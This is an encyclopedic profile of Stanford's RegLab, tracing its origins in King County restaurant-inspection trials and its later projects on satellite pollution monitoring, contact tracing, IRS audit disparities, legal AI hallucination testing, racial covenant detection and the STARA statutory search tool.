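# Stanford RegLab: its history, its people and its place at Stanford

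## What RegLab is and how it was founded, 2018 to early 2020

The Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab, or RegLab, is a research group at Stanford Law School that works with government agencies to build and test tools based on data science and artificial intelligence. Daniel E. Ho, a professor of law and political science, leads the research as faculty director, and Preeti Hehmeyer oversees strategy and daily operations as executive director, according to Stanford Law School's announcement *Stanford RegLab Names Preeti Hehmeyer as Executive Director*. The team consists of engineers, data scientists, social scientists and legal experts. Its partner agencies usually supply a project's data or setting and, according to RegLab, range from federal departments to single cities.

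Much of the lab's work consists of demonstration projects, in which it builds a tool or method with one agency to find out whether it works and whether other agencies could use it. The lab's home page, *Stanford’s RegLab builds the evidence base and technology for effective governance*, groups its projects into compliance (helping agencies enforce water, health and antidiscrimination law), adjudication (an agency's decisions on individual cases, such as claims for benefits), policy evaluation, and research methods.

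Many of the tools use machine learning, which Stanford News' *Stanford scholars show how machine learning can help environmental monitoring and enforcement* (2019) explains as "teaching a computer how to identify and analyze patterns in data". The computer learns from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. For one early project, Ho and a colleague gave a model aerial images in which people had already marked poultry farms. The model learned to recognize the long rectangular barns and could then look for them in images nobody had checked.

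### The problem the lab addresses

American agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases and hold records on all of them, but they employ few people who can analyze those records. In testimony to a Senate committee titled *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, Ho (2023) gave the example of the Social Security Administration, whose judges can hear more than half a million disability appeals a year. Of the people who finish a doctorate in AI, 65% go into industry and fewer than 2% into government. Ho also described a Stanford doctoral student who gave up on a government job, frustrated by the agency's decades-old software and lack of computing power.

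Volume on this scale makes consistency hard. In a 2016 essay that Stanford Law School republished, Ho and Becky Elias, a public health manager in Seattle, cited evidence that judges in Social Security disability cases granted claims at rates from 4% to 98%, and that immigration judges in New York granted asylum at rates from 6% to 91%. The asylum figures are stronger evidence of inconsistency because those judges received their cases without regard to merit, so differences in the strength of the cases are unlikely to explain the spread.

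University researchers have the skills to study such problems, but contracting costs and data restrictions often prevent them from doing so. Ho designed RegLab to lower those barriers and to work with an agency for longer than a single study, according to the Haas Center's March 2026 profile, *Daniel E. Ho receives Roland Prize for public service*. The lab chooses projects based on their public benefit, the partner's readiness and the fit with the lab's expertise.

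### Ho's work before the lab

Ho had a background in both law and statistics. Ho's 2019 curriculum vitae lists a doctorate in government from Harvard (2004) and a law degree from Yale (2005), followed by a year as clerk to a federal appeals judge in Washington. The dissertation was on causal inference, the methods for working out whether one thing caused another. Ho joined the Stanford law faculty in 2006.

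The early papers apply those methods to courts, elections and regulation. Several measure how Supreme Court justices vote. In another, Ho and the political scientist Kosuke Imai use California's lottery for the order of names on its ballots to estimate how much a candidate's position on the page matters. Ho, Imai and two others also wrote MatchIt, a free program that pairs similar cases before a researcher compares them.

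Ho's research on restaurant inspection led to work with an agency. In a 2012 study of restaurant grading in 17 large jurisdictions, he found that inspectors often scored the same restaurant very differently from one visit to the next, and that grades drifted upward once restaurants had to post them. King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, was then considering its own grading system. Elias, who ran the county's food program, told Stanford Lawyer that officials were looking into window signs that would sum up each restaurant's inspections. The county had about 11,000 food businesses to inspect, and in 2014 it brought Ho in to help evaluate the plan.

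A grade means little if it depends on which inspector gives it, so the first project tested peer review among the inspectors. Ho and Elias ran it as a randomized controlled trial, in which participants are randomly assigned either to use the new method or to carry on as usual. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, apart from the method, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the method.

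Half of the inspectors went into the peer-review group. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week inspecting with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading inspections, and each scored the violations separately before comparing notes. The group also met weekly to discuss the parts of the health code that caused the most disagreement, and the county wrote guidance on those items. The other half inspected alone, as before.

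Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, reported that two inspectors looking at the same kitchen disagreed 60% of the time. Ho measured the program's effect using more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in both groups had carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations detected by 17% to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to write up violations, which narrowed the gap between strict and lenient inspectors. Managers had worried that staff would resent the scrutiny, but inspectors instead learned from one another. Three mentioned learning from a veteran who asked delis to take apart their meat slicers, since a slicer can look spotless and still be dirty inside.

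King County made peer review a standard practice and extended it to the inspectors who had served as the comparison group. A second trial measured whether fewer people fell ill, which the first had not, and its result was less welcome. The county introduced its restaurant grades in phases, so the researchers could compare areas that had them with areas that did not yet have them. Independent inspectors, trained in part by the Food and Drug Administration, also visited restaurants and recorded risky food handling without reporting anything to the owners. This gave the researchers a measure that the county's own inspectors could not influence.

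In *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, Ho and Elias (2019) report that eighteen months into the rollout, grading had no appreciable effect on foodborne illness, hospital admissions or risky kitchen practices. County inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but independent visits found no sign that kitchens had become safer, so grading seems to have made inspectors more lenient. Ho and Elias thought it unlikely that the county would drop the grades, because the public and the county executive liked them. They concluded that officials who champion a program want studies that show it works, and that committing to a published analysis plan in advance protects researchers from pressure to produce them.

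These two trials used most of what became RegLab's method. An agency supplied the setting and the records, the researchers built randomization into the agency's rollout of a change, and the partners wrote software that others could use, in this case free code for calculating the grades.

### Dating the lab and its mission

The best evidence for the founding date is Ho's 2019 curriculum vitae, which lists him as RegLab's director from 2018. The partnership with King County began before the lab had its current name. Ho and Elias write that the county engaged "what is now" RegLab in 2014, and the author note to their 2016 essay identifies Ho only as a law professor.

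The Haas Center's March 2026 profile puts the launch "six years ago", which would mean 2020. That is too late, since Ho was using the title by 2019 and a Stanford University biography from September of that year describes the lab as already working with agencies. The phrase is probably a loose count or refers to when the lab began to grow.

No launch announcement has been found, and RegLab's news archive goes back only to April 2023. The nearest thing is an undated Stanford Law School notice, *Ho Joins HAI Leadership Team; Founding Director of RegLab*, which names Ho as founding director but gives no founding date. The notice must come from about 2019, because it describes the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), a university-wide institute that opened that year, as newly launched.

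RegLab also has no obvious first grant. In 2018 the GRACE Communications Foundation gave $50,000 for work on the Clean Water Act, but Ho lists the money among his personal awards. When the farm-finding model came out in April 2019, Stanford News credited that foundation and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research and did not mention RegLab. Most likely, Ho gave a name in 2018 to a set of partnerships that already existed, and the name took a year or two to catch on even within the university.

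Part of the reason for having a lab was that Stanford has no school of public policy and was considering, around that time, how to do more policy work without one. Ho told The Stanford Daily (*Researchers discuss use of artificial intelligence in government agencies*, 2020) that the faculty were still working out "the right institutional vehicles" for research with practical effect. In 2026, Ho described the lab as a response to frustration that the best new work in data science and AI had little contact with the public programs people most depend on.

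The mission statement has changed since then, though seemingly more in wording than in substance. In September 2019 the lab's purpose was to work with agencies to "design and evaluate programs, policies, and technologies to modernize governance". Ho and Elias emphasized "rigorous demonstration projects using data science and technology" the same year. RegLab now says it "builds the evidence base and technology for effective government" with agencies "at every level", and it names frontier AI alongside machine learning and causal inference.

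RegLab's description now lists building technology alongside producing evidence, whereas in 2019 technologies came last in a list of things to design and evaluate. The description itself also now mentions AI. The reference to every level of government is more recent than the practice, since RegLab's first partner was a county health department. A longer profile, Stanford RegLab's *Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab)*, adds the goal of training people who will go on to work in government.

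### "Administering by Algorithm" and "Government by Algorithm"

While the lab was taking shape, Ho helped lead a project to find out how much AI the federal government already used, a question nobody had answered systematically. The project began as a Stanford Law School course in early 2019. Its client was the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small federal agency that recommends improvements to other agencies' procedures.

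Stanford Law School's course description, *Administering by Algorithm*, offered students a chance to lead work on a "first-of-its-kind report". Ho taught the course with David Freeman Engstrom, another Stanford law professor; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court; and Catherine Sharkey of New York University (NYU). According to Stanford News' *Stanford Policy Lab Explores Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the instructors put 25 students into teams that mixed lawyers with computer scientists. Each team searched a group of agencies for algorithms that helped make decisions, judged whether each one was AI or something far more basic, and then talked to officials about particular systems.

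The 122-page report *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) came out in February 2020. The researchers started from a list of roughly 300 federal bodies and removed military and intelligence organizations and those with fewer than 400 employees, which left 142. Between January and August 2019 they searched public sources for each one, including agency websites, press releases and testimony to Congress. They found 157 uses of machine learning at 64 of the 142 agencies (45%).

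The 45% figure became the headline, but it includes agencies that were only planning or piloting a tool. About 7% of the agencies accounted for 70% of the 157 uses, and only a third of the uses were in full operation. Agency staff had built 53% of the tools themselves, which was more surprising given how much of the debate concerned private contractors.

Computer scientists on the team also rated how advanced each tool was. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, counted as low. A carefully tuned random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, counted as medium. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, could count as high. The computer scientists rated only 12% of the uses as high, but for 61% the public documents had too little detail for any rating. Among the uses they could rate, 31% were high. The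 evidence that the tools were backward is therefore weaker than the 12% suggests, and the lack of documentation is itself a finding.

Seven case studies, based on interviews with officials, add detail missing from the survey. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, a random forest trained on past company filings helped staff identify which of more than 7,000 companies might be manipulating their reported earnings. The Social Security Administration had tried grouping similar disability appeals so that staff could handle one kind of case at a time, and it reported that processing time fell by 12%.

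In one recommendation, Engstrom and colleagues applied the logic of the King County trials to AI. They proposed that agencies set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without the algorithm. Comparing these with the rest would show when the software had gone wrong, or when officials had begun to defer to it too readily. In a review for Jotwell, a site where academics recommend recent work, a law scholar welcomed the report as the system-wide study the field had been missing.

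The report was not a RegLab product. Its lead authors were the four instructors, and students wrote or co-wrote much of it. Ho wrote the Social Security chapter with a law student, Derin McLeod, and Shawn Musgrave, a research assistant, wrote the chapter on automated mail delivery alone. The release from Stanford Law School (2020) credits 30 Stanford students and five from NYU and does not mention RegLab. The law school's catalogue lists the report under its Law and Policy Lab, a separate program. The Stanford and NYU law schools, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research and HAI funded the work. Stanford HAI (2020) dates its funding to March 2019, and Ho's curriculum vitae lists a $75,000 HAI seed grant to Ho, Engstrom and Cuéllar that year.

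The report mentions RegLab only in its biographies, which list Ho as the lab's director and Engstrom as an affiliate, and in its acknowledgments, which note feedback from a RegLab meeting. Its advice to agencies is more closely tied to RegLab. Engstrom and colleagues urged agencies to build technical skill among their own staff and, because budgets and hiring rules made that slow, to also seek help outside the commercial market, including from universities. Ho had been providing this kind of university help to King County since 2014.

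## From pollution control to tax audits and legal AI, 2020 to mid-2024

After 2020, RegLab's work expanded to cover pollution, public health, taxation and the AI tools that lawyers use. The environmental work built on the poultry-farm model that Ho and a colleague had developed by 2019.

### Livestock farms and winter manure

A large hog farm can produce more than one and a half times as much waste as the people of Philadelphia. Yet no federal agency has reliable records of where such farms are, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The poultry model was a way to fill in missing farm locations. The next project studied winter manure spreading, which probably sends more pollution into streams when fields are frozen. Wisconsin generally forbids farms to spread liquid manure in February and March, but it relies on them to report their own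 spreading.

*Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* (Chugg, Rothbacher and colleagues, 2022) describes a system the researchers built to monitor 330 large Wisconsin farms. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, had already located the farms by searching satellite images by eye. The researchers obtained near-daily images in which each pixel covers three meters, and they trained students and staff to recognize the streaks that a manure spreader leaves in snow. At least two people labeled each image. The team then trained an object-detection model on the labels to draw a box around each patch of likely spreading.

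To estimate how much spreading occurred in February and March 2022, the researchers grouped the model's detections by confidence and checked a random sample from each group. They multiplied the share of real events in each sample by the size of the group, then added up the results. In the most confident group, 61% of detections marked a real event that the model had not already counted. Among images with no detection, 4% contained an event.

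The researchers estimated a total of 951 events, with a 68% interval of 700 to 1,203. The more usual 95% interval would run from roughly 460 to 1,440. The true figure is probably higher, because the images covered only the land within about 500 meters of each farm.

Wisconsin can approve this kind of spreading in an emergency, so not all of it was illegal, and the state could not supply a full list of its approvals. But the farms' self-reports were clearly incomplete. The team looked for reports for more than 30 randomly chosen spreading events and found public ones for 13. Only four of those reports listed the event.

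The project's partner was the Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group. It used the system to investigate suspected sites at the end of that winter and planned to send volunteers out weekly the following winter. This tested the model in practice, but the project had no partner with the power to fine a farm.

### Contact tracing in Santa Clara County

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the lab worked with the public health department of Santa Clara County, California, which has 1.9 million residents. At the peak, more than 900 contact tracers called people who had tested positive and asked whom they might have infected. In August 2020, only about 60 tracers spoke Spanish. The county assigned cases without regard to language, so tracers often had to add an interpreter to the call.

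Laboratory reports usually gave only a patient's name, birth date and address. In *A language-matching model to improve equity and efficiency of COVID-19 contact tracing*, Lu, Anderson and colleagues (2021) combined these details with census and voter data to estimate who was likely to speak mainly Spanish. They built a random forest but deployed a simpler scoring method because county leaders wanted one they could understand. In a test on voter records, 88% of the people it flagged were Spanish speakers.

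The county sent flagged cases to a seven-person team made up mostly of fluent Spanish speakers. When there were more cases than the team could take, it received a selection drawn by lottery, and the rest served as the comparison group. The trial ran from December 2020 to February 2021 and covered 3,258 cases. The county's system for assigning cases broke down during the winter surge, and the team handled only 311 of the 1,599 cases meant for it.

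The researchers therefore estimated the effect in two ways. They first compared everyone by original assignment, regardless of who made the call. On this measure, tracers completed interviews about three hours sooner on average, and the share completed on the day a case opened rose by 5 percentage points. The second estimate covered only cases that reached the team because of the matching. For these, the time saved was nearly 14 hours and the same-day share rose by 12 percentage points.

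Some evidence also suggested that fewer patients refused to talk, but only about 2% of the comparison group had refused. Language matching did not raise the share of interviews tracers eventually completed or the number of contacts patients named. It made contact tracing faster, which matters when people are infectious for only a few days, but the trial did not measure whether it prevented infections. The county extended language matching to its whole contact-tracing operation, and California considered adopting it statewide.

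### Racial disparities in tax audits

The lab's study of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a much larger effect on policy. Ho and Jacob Goldin, a law professor and economist at the University of Chicago, jointly supervised the study, which involved researchers from Stanford, other universities, the IRS and the Treasury Department. The team examined whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others, even though the agency does not record race or use it to select returns.

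Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analyzed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits. They first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighborhood. Mortgage applications supplied the racial makeup of first names, and the census supplied it for surnames and for small areas of 600 to 3,000 people. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, combines them:

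Pr(Black | first name, surname, area) ∝ Pr(first name | Black) × Pr(surname | Black) × Pr(area | Black) × Pr(Black)

The researchers made the same calculation for non-Black taxpayers and scaled the two results to add up to 1. The method assumes that names and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not exactly true. Even so, the average estimate was 12.2%, close to the Black share of the population.

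Individual guesses can be wrong, and the errors could distort the comparison of audit rates. The researchers dealt with this by calculating the gap in two ways that err in opposite directions. The first splits each return between the two groups, so that a taxpayer with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line relating the probability of being Black to the chance of an audit. If D is the true gap, Y is 1 for an audited return and 0 otherwise, B is 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 otherwise, and b is the estimated probability, then in a very large sample:

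- first estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)
- second estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the first line is positive if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The covariance in the second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. When both are positive, the first estimate is too low and the second too high, so the true gap lies between them. To check the signs, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which list self-reported race. Both covariances were positive there. The national range therefore depends on North Carolina being reasonably typical.

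The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. At the time, it audited about 0.54% of all returns.

Much of the gap came from the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that the government pays even when it exceeds the tax they owe. The IRS audits people who claim the credit more often than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it. This explains only part of the gap, because Black claimants were also 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. According to Time, Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims for the credit and faced 43% of the audits related to it.

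An audit can be serious for these households. The IRS conducts nearly all audits of claimants by mail and usually holds back the refund until the audit ends. If a taxpayer does not reply, the IRS generally disallows the claim.

### How the choice of target produced the gap

Black claimants faced more audits than others who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so Elzayn and colleagues ruled out larger underpayments as the main cause of the disparity. They then examined what the selection software was designed to find.

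Ordinary audits could not answer that question because they reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to examine. The researchers instead used nearly 72,000 research audits, in which the IRS selects returns at random and checks almost every line. They could then simulate different selection rules and see whom each would have picked.

The IRS's main program for auditing claimants was designed to find credits that people should not have received. A rule with that target selected Black claimants more often than others. When the researchers changed the target to the total amount of underreported tax, the rule selected Black claimants less often than others.

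The reason is that Black and non-Black claimants tended to make different kinds of errors. A self-employed person may hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. The government then loses both the credit and the tax on the hidden income, but a model built to find improper credits counts only the credit. The claimants who underreported most in this way were disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black claimants were more likely to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim, and those errors lead almost entirely to improper credits.

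The target did not fully explain the actual gap, which was larger than differences in improper credits would imply. The researchers suspected that some of the data the IRS used, such as proxies for child custody, predicted errors less well for some groups. They could not publish details of the confidential selection model, so this part of the evidence is only suggestive. The alternative target would involve auditing business income, which costs more per case but would also uncover more unpaid tax.

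### What the IRS changed

The team released the study as a working paper in January 2023, and IRS Commissioner Werfel acknowledged the disparity that May. In a September letter to Congress, Werfel (2023) wrote that the agency's own research had confirmed the study's general findings. He said the IRS had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live and would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the credit and similar benefits. It would also test two new ways of selecting cases and publish the results.

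The IRS division responsible for Earned Income Tax Credit audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, down 53% from 183,607 in fiscal 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Besides the study, the IRS faced pressure from the Treasury, which had told it in 2022 not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households earning under $400,000.

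Fewer credit audits should narrow the overall gap, because these audits were a major cause of it, but reducing their number does not by itself make selection among claimants fairer. Fairer selection depended on a new scoring model and the two pilots, one of which tested the study's idea of looking for larger errors in business income. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, neither pilot had produced results and the IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

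GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) also reported that the IRS counted an audit as having found an error even if the taxpayer had not replied, and that it used past results to plan new audits. IRS officials said their research showed that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. The agency could therefore target people who do not answer letters instead of people who owe tax. The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed them as open after the IRS provided updates in January 2025.

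The IRS lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025 (Williamson and Chen, 2026, *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*), and its audits collected $3.5 billion less that fiscal year (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). In September 2026, Hood reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fell mainly on taxpayers with the highest and lowest incomes. This suggests that low-income taxpayers remain a focus, but it does not show whether the racial gap has changed. The pilots have no known public results, and it is unclear whether the partnership with the Stanford researchers has continued.

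### Legal AI and the dispute over "Hallucination-Free?"

The lab also helped build datasets for legal AI. CaseHOLD (2021) is a benchmark of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives a passage from a court opinion that cites another case, and asks which of five statements correctly describes the ruling in that case. The researchers found that first training a model on legal text helped most when the task closely resembled that text.

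Pile of Law (2022), led by Peter Henderson, contains about 256 gigabytes of court opinions, contracts, regulations and other documents for training language models. Henderson and colleagues also examined how courts and agencies treat private or offensive material, as a guide to what developers should filter out. LegalBench (2023), led by Neel Guha, combines 162 tasks from lawyers and others to test different kinds of legal reasoning.

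Most LegalBench tasks give the model the text it needs, but legal research starts with finding the relevant law. By 2023 the main legal publishers were selling AI tools that did this. The tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

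Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested those claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, which Stanford HAI described as the work of RegLab and HAI researchers. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later choose the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general legal research questions, 70 concerned particular courts or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption to see whether the tool would correct it.

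The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so the term covered more than invented cases. When asked about the opinions of a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, LexisNexis's tool gave a working link to a real case that a different judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues argued that such errors are more dangerous than invented cases because a lawyer has to read the source to notice them.

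The first version of the study, released in May 2024, reported that LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI answered 18% accurately and gave no usable answer to most of the rest. Both hallucinated on more than 17% of questions, but less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that answered without a legal database.

Critics objected that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong product to test. It searches a library of guides and templates, while Thomson Reuters's main research tool was AI-Assisted Research on its Westlaw platform. One law firm's knowledge officer gave AI-Assisted Research a question that Ask Practical Law AI had failed and got a correct answer. Ho told LawNext, in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access,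 which in Ho's view showed a lack of transparency. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis complained that nobody had contacted it, and said that its own data showed far fewer hallucinations and that it had since released a new version.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to its Westlaw tool, and they published a revision in June. The tool answered 42% of questions accurately, well above the rate for Ask Practical Law AI, but it hallucinated on 33%, nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. The critics had been right that the first comparison was unfair, but testing the proper product did not clear the company as they had expected.

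Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, in which lawyers graded answers to hundreds of real research questions, showed about 90% accuracy. It said the study included types of questions that its customers rarely asked. This objection is partly fair, because the researchers designed their questions to probe weaknesses, not to match the mix a law firm would ask. But only 22 of the 202 questions rested on a false premise, and general research questions were the largest group. The company did not publish its test questions, so outsiders could not check the 90% figure. The study's error rates describe products from early 2024 and do not show how accurate today's products are.

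### Advice on regulating AI

Ho also advised Congress, including in his May 2023 Senate testimony about the government's shortage of AI specialists. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI directed agencies to hire specialists faster. In March 2024, the White House budget office issued a memo requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and to test systems that could affect people's rights or safety. These measures fit Ho's advice, but many others were asking for the same things, so this is weak evidence that he influenced them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The budget office replaced the memo that April but kept the chief AI officers and a version of the safeguards.

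Ho and colleagues were more cautious about regulating private AI companies. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) argued that hastily written rules might "distract, fail, or backfire". In AI, "alignment" means making a system's behavior match human values, and the brief applied the word to regulation. A law requiring AI to be fair, for example, does not settle what fairness means or whether a developer can achieve it.

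A longer version, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), examined four popular proposals: making companies disclose information about their systems, register them, obtain a license or undergo audits. It assessed whether the technology and the government's capacity were good enough for each to work. Auditors, for instance, need a standard to audit against, and experts do not agree on how to turn values such as trustworthiness into one.

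The 2023 brief recommended that the government first learn more about the risks and reliability of AI, because Guha and colleagues thought it dangerous for legislators to depend on a few companies for that knowledge. But companies may not share what they know unless a law makes them. Disclosure and registration rules are ways to get that information, so the argument for waiting is stronger for licensing than for disclosure or registration.

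## Work with states, counties and cities, and tests of AI, mid-2024 to 2026

Since mid-2024, most of the partners RegLab has announced have been states, counties and cities. The last item in its news archive about work with a federal agency, the IRS, dates from April 2025. The lab has since named San Francisco, San Diego, Colorado, New York, California and Maryland as partners. In San Diego, it used computer vision, software that interprets images, to help plan road maintenance.

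The shift toward state and local work is real, but smaller than the announcements suggest. RegLab had worked with counties from the start, and its search of Santa Clara County's deeds began in October 2022, two years before it appeared in the lab's news. The Colorado project grew out of a partnership with the federal Department of Labor. The change is that states now use the lab's main tools, and new federal partnerships no longer appear in its news. The timing matches the federal staff cuts of 2025, but that does not prove the cuts were the cause, and federal work may have continued unannounced.

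### Racist clauses in Santa Clara County deeds

In the first half of the twentieth century, many American property deeds contained racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948 and Congress made them illegal in 1968, but the wording remains in the records. A 2021 California law requires all 58 counties to find and redact it.

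Santa Clara County has about 24 million property records, totaling 84 million pages. In late 2022, two employees read 89,000 pages by hand and found roughly 400 racial covenants. Los Angeles County hired a private firm to search its records over seven years for $8 million. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes how RegLab and Santa Clara's recorder automated the search of 5.2 million pages from before 1980. Copies at the usual fees would have cost more than $13 million, so the partners signed a data-sharing agreement.

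Software first converted each scanned page into text. Searching that text for racial terms is not enough, because "white" is also a surname and part of street names, and scanning errors turn "Caucasian" into "Caucian". The researchers therefore fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small language model that anyone can download and run, which means they continued its training on examples of a single task. The examples came from 3,801 pages that people had labeled, including deeds from Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania that exposed the model to more varied wording.

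When the system finds a covenant, it draws a box around the clause on the original image and sends the page to the county. A county lawyer must approve each redaction, and the county keeps an unredacted copy.

The researchers held back 739 labeled pages to compare methods:

| Method | Covenant pages found | Other pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 97.1% | 28.9% |
| Keyword search allowing for misspellings | 89.8% | 2.2% |
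| GPT-3.5, given two examples | 96.1% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 99.4% | 0% |

Searching the full collection was harder than this test. About 70% of the test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 in the collection, and the Santa Clara test pages all predated the 1940s. On the full collection, the model wrongly flagged clauses from the 1970s that banned discrimination. The team discarded low-confidence results and any clause containing the phrase "fair housing", then checked a random sample of 200 of the remaining flagged pages. Two were wrong, so about 99% of the final results were correct.

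The number of covenants the model missed is less certain. That figure depends on the labeled pages, most of which the researchers had chosen by searching for racial terms, so covenants with unusual wording were less likely to be in the test.

Running the model took six days and cost $258 in computing. The researchers estimated that one employee reading a page a minute would have needed almost ten years and cost $1.4 million, and that GPT-3.5 would have cost $13,634. The $258 excludes the researchers' time, the labeling and the legal review, and seems to exclude converting the scans to text, which took 215 hours.

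The search found roughly 7,500 deeds with covenants, and lawyers had confirmed more than 4,500 of them by the time the paper came out. Surani and colleagues used the deeds' references to old maps to locate the properties. They estimated that covenants applied to one in four properties in the county in 1950. Ten developers appeared to be responsible for about a third of the covenants. A cemetery on land owned by the city of San Jose began selling whites-only burial plots in 1925, which complicates the usual account of covenants as purely private discrimination.

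### STARA and policy sludge

RegLab's Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) searches a body of law for whatever kind of provision the user describes, whereas the covenant model searches many records for one kind of clause. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues built STARA because governments often do not know what their own laws require (*What Is the Law?*, 2025). In San Francisco, for example, a civil grand jury found that the city had no central list of its commissions (Stanford HAI and RegLab, 2025).

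Many AI research tools retrieve the passages that best match a question, which is a poor way to find every relevant provision. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) explains how STARA works through a whole code instead:

1. Software splits the code into provisions and records where each one sits in the code's structure.
2. It adds the context needed to understand each provision, such as definitions, cross-references and the section above it.
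3. An optional keyword filter removes text that is unlikely to matter, which saves computing.
4. A language model judges each remaining provision against the user's criteria, such as whether it requires an agency to write a report.

The developers tested STARA against three lists compiled by hand. On tasks such as listing federal crimes and the reports Congress requires, it found nearly all the known provisions with few false matches. It also found hundreds that the compilers had missed. The tests covered one legal code at a time, so they did not measure its accuracy in comparing all 50 states.

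San Francisco was the first government to act on the results. RegLab used the tool to find every report required by the city's codes and resolutions, which total nearly 16 million words. The city attorney's office then asked departments which reports they still needed. In June 2025 the office proposed deleting or consolidating 174 reporting requirements, or 36% of those open to amendment, according to the office's *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology*.

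A year later, the city's Board of Supervisors considered a 362-page ordinance from the same collaboration. It would remove about 150 sections of the code and modify a few dozen more, Mission Local (2026) reported. One section required a regular report on newspaper racks, the last of which the city had removed by 2025. The board's clerk warned that the official summary left out some changes. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's Claude to work out what the ordinance did, and asked if the city should stop tracking whether women earned the same as men.

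The board postponed the vote for two weeks and restored several reports, including ones on domestic violence and sexual harassment. It passed the ordinance 7–4 on July 14, 2026, according to Mission Local (2026). Opponents objected that the city would audit its use of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The dispute was about policy, not about whether the AI had found the right provisions. STARA can list reporting requirements, but deciding which ones are useless is a political choice, and the ordinance put more than a hundred such choices into a single vote.

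New York used RegLab's methods to search 18 million words of law, Ho said in *Cutting Red Tape* (2026), published by the governor's office. The office identified thousands of rules for review this way, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul announces ‘regulatory reset’ aimed at reviewing state regulations* (2026). On July 8, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered agencies to look for unused reports, inactive commissions, excessive fees and requirements to mail or fax documents, according to Orrick's *New York governor directs agencies to review outdated regulations* (2026).

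That October the state announced 75 changes at 17 agencies. According to *New York advances 75 reforms covering college costs* (2026), they include less duplicate health care reporting and broader qualifications for child care workers. King reported in *New York trying to purge some outdated regulations* (2026) that the state was also clearing out rules about the year-2000 computer bug. It is unclear how many of these changes began with RegLab's search.

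California and Maryland had mainly produced better information by July 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026). In California, the number of required reports grew 400% between 2000 and 2025, and agencies may never have completed 30% of the ongoing ones. The researchers collected data on how often people downloaded reports, and the state was using the results to turn paper reports into online dashboards.

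In Maryland, RegLab helped four agencies estimate the cost and usefulness of their reports. The agencies named 20% of the reports as candidates for elimination or merger. Jonny Dorsey, the state's secretary of service and civic innovation, told Stanford RegLab (2026) that the work had produced "a full accounting of what agencies are asked to produce".

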